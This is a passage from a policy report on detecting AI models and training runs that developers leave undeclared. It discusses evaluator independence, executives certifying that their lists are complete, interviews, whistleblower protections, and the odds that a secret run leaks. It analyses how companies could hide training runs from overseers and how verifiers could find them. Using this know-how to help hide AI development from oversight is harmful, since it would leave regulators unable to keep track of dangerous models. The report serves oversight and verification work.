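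METR stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the pilot report, and a colleague without the conflict of interest reviewed the work of the person who had received the job offer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organization accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Job offers can also tempt bank examiners, and US law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the regulator before they can work for a bank they recently examined.

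Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not hold shares in a company or depend on it financially. It planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them. Public money would make evaluators less financially dependent on the company, but METR would still need the company's permission to enter the building.

An evaluator's dependence on the company matters more when looking for missing models than in most of METR's work so far. Measuring a model's abilities checks a claim that the company wants to make, but an evaluator who asks for storage logs because a model might be missing is suggesting that the company has lied or lost track of its work. METR's current proposals cover safety incidents, control of internal agents and the pace of research. They do not include a search for undeclared models, which a company could refuse without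 legal penalty.

Expertise is another constraint. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that reviewers need skills suited to the system they are examining, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Tracing thousands of jobs to a declaration requires knowledge of schedulers and accounts, a different skill from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

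### Making an omission a lie

An executive who leaves a model off a voluntary list may have broken no law. In the United States, a knowingly false statement to the federal government can bring up to five years in prison, but silence is generally a crime only when someone had a duty to speak. A signed statement can close this gap. An executive could certify, for example:

*After reasonable inquiry, I confirm that this list includes every training run above 100,000 chip-hours on any chips that the company owned, rented or controlled this quarter.*

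With this wording, a missing run makes the statement false. Words such as "rented or controlled" make it harder to leave something out by reading the rule narrowly, and "after reasonable inquiry" gives the executive a reason to look for runs that a team has forgotten.

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company have had to certify its financial reports and take responsibility for the internal controls behind them. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the act was wilful. Prosecutors have to prove that the person who signed knew the report was false. In the first trial of a chief executive under this law, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth in 2005, although the company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion and all five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.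 If an AI developer's chief executive had to certify that it had disclosed every training run, one who preferred not to know about a secret run could sign honestly, so the engineers in charge of the chips should probably sign as well.

Current AI law imposes much weaker penalties. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of a large training run, and a company that never claims its list is complete makes no false statement by leaving a model out.

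### Interviews and whistleblowers

An interviewer can ask about things that no record covers, such as the best model an employee has used since July. Staff who answer separately would have to agree on a story in advance to deceive the interviewer consistently. Finding the right people to interview is difficult. Suppose 30 of a company's 3,000 employees know about a secret model. Fifteen interviews with randomly chosen staff would have only a 14% chance of including at least one of them, and a 90% chance would take more than 200 interviews. Evaluators would do better to start with the staff who allocate chips, manage storage and pay suppliers. The evaluator has to choose whom to interview, because a company with something to hide would offer people who don't know about it.

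A whistleblower can tell verifiers where to look, and they can then confirm the claim for themselves. In August 2002, an Iranian exile group publicly named Natanz as the site of a secret nuclear facility. IAEA inspectors visited the following February and found a uranium enrichment plant under construction. Someone reporting an undisclosed AI model could similarly name a cluster and a date, which a verifier could compare with power readings or bills. Without such evidence, the company could dismiss the report as motivated by a grudge.

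The legal protection for such a person depends on where they work and what they report.

| Law | Who it protects | Would it cover a report of a missing model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | If the omission breaks the Act, or the model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | If the employee reasonably believes the omission breaks a law |
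| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and some others | If the developer had to notify the AI Office of the model |

In the first two cases, an employee who is right about the facts can still have no protection, because California doesn't require a complete list. An engineer who notices an unexplained job on 20,000 chips may also fall outside SB 53, whose protections are for staff who work on safety risks. The EU comes closest because of its two-week notice, but lawyers could dispute whether that covers a purely internal model. An engineer dismissed in San Francisco would also find it hard to use European law.

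The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect people who report serious dangers from AI even when nobody has broken a law. A legal duty to file a complete list of models and training runs would also help, because any employee could then report a deliberate omission as a violation.

Protection after the fact may not be enough for someone with a large stake in the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported on them. A regulator could also offer rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. Under SB 53, a reward of 30% of the largest fine would be $300,000, which is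 less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

### How many people would have to keep the secret?

People often argue that a large secret project can't last because someone always talks. How strong this argument is depends on how many people know about the project and how likely each one is to speak. If *n* people know about a model, and each has an independent chance *p* of revealing it in a year, the probability that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for random sampling.

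| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of talking | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

Nobody knows the right value of *p* for AI companies. Their staff seem willing to talk, since more than two dozen sources discussed unreleased models with Axios. But those models were common knowledge inside the companies, and people may guard a secret more carefully when revealing it would expose them or their friends to prosecution. The fraud at HealthSouth involved at least 15 people and lasted about six years. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and the public didn't learn what they had achieved until the 1970s. Few of them knew the whole story, and a company can divide up knowledge in the same way, since the engineers who keep 20,000 chips running don't need to know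 what the chips are training.

The number of people needed also depends on the run. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists roughly 200 contributors. Muennighoff and colleagues' paper on a fine-tuning experiment that took about seven chip-hours has ten authors, but one competent engineer could repeat the experiment. The argument that a hidden run would involve too many people to stay secret is therefore fairly strong for a new model trained from scratch and very weak for a variant of an existing one.

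AI is also reducing the number of people needed for large runs. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, though METR treated this as very loose evidence. Assuming each person has a 1% chance of leaking within a year, the chance of a leak in that time would fall from 45% to 18% if AI let 20 people do the work of 60. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described early signs that it soon might. A secret training run might then need only a few researchers. They would still have to get the chips, so people in finance, at the cloud company or in the data centre could notice the run even if they had never heard of the model.
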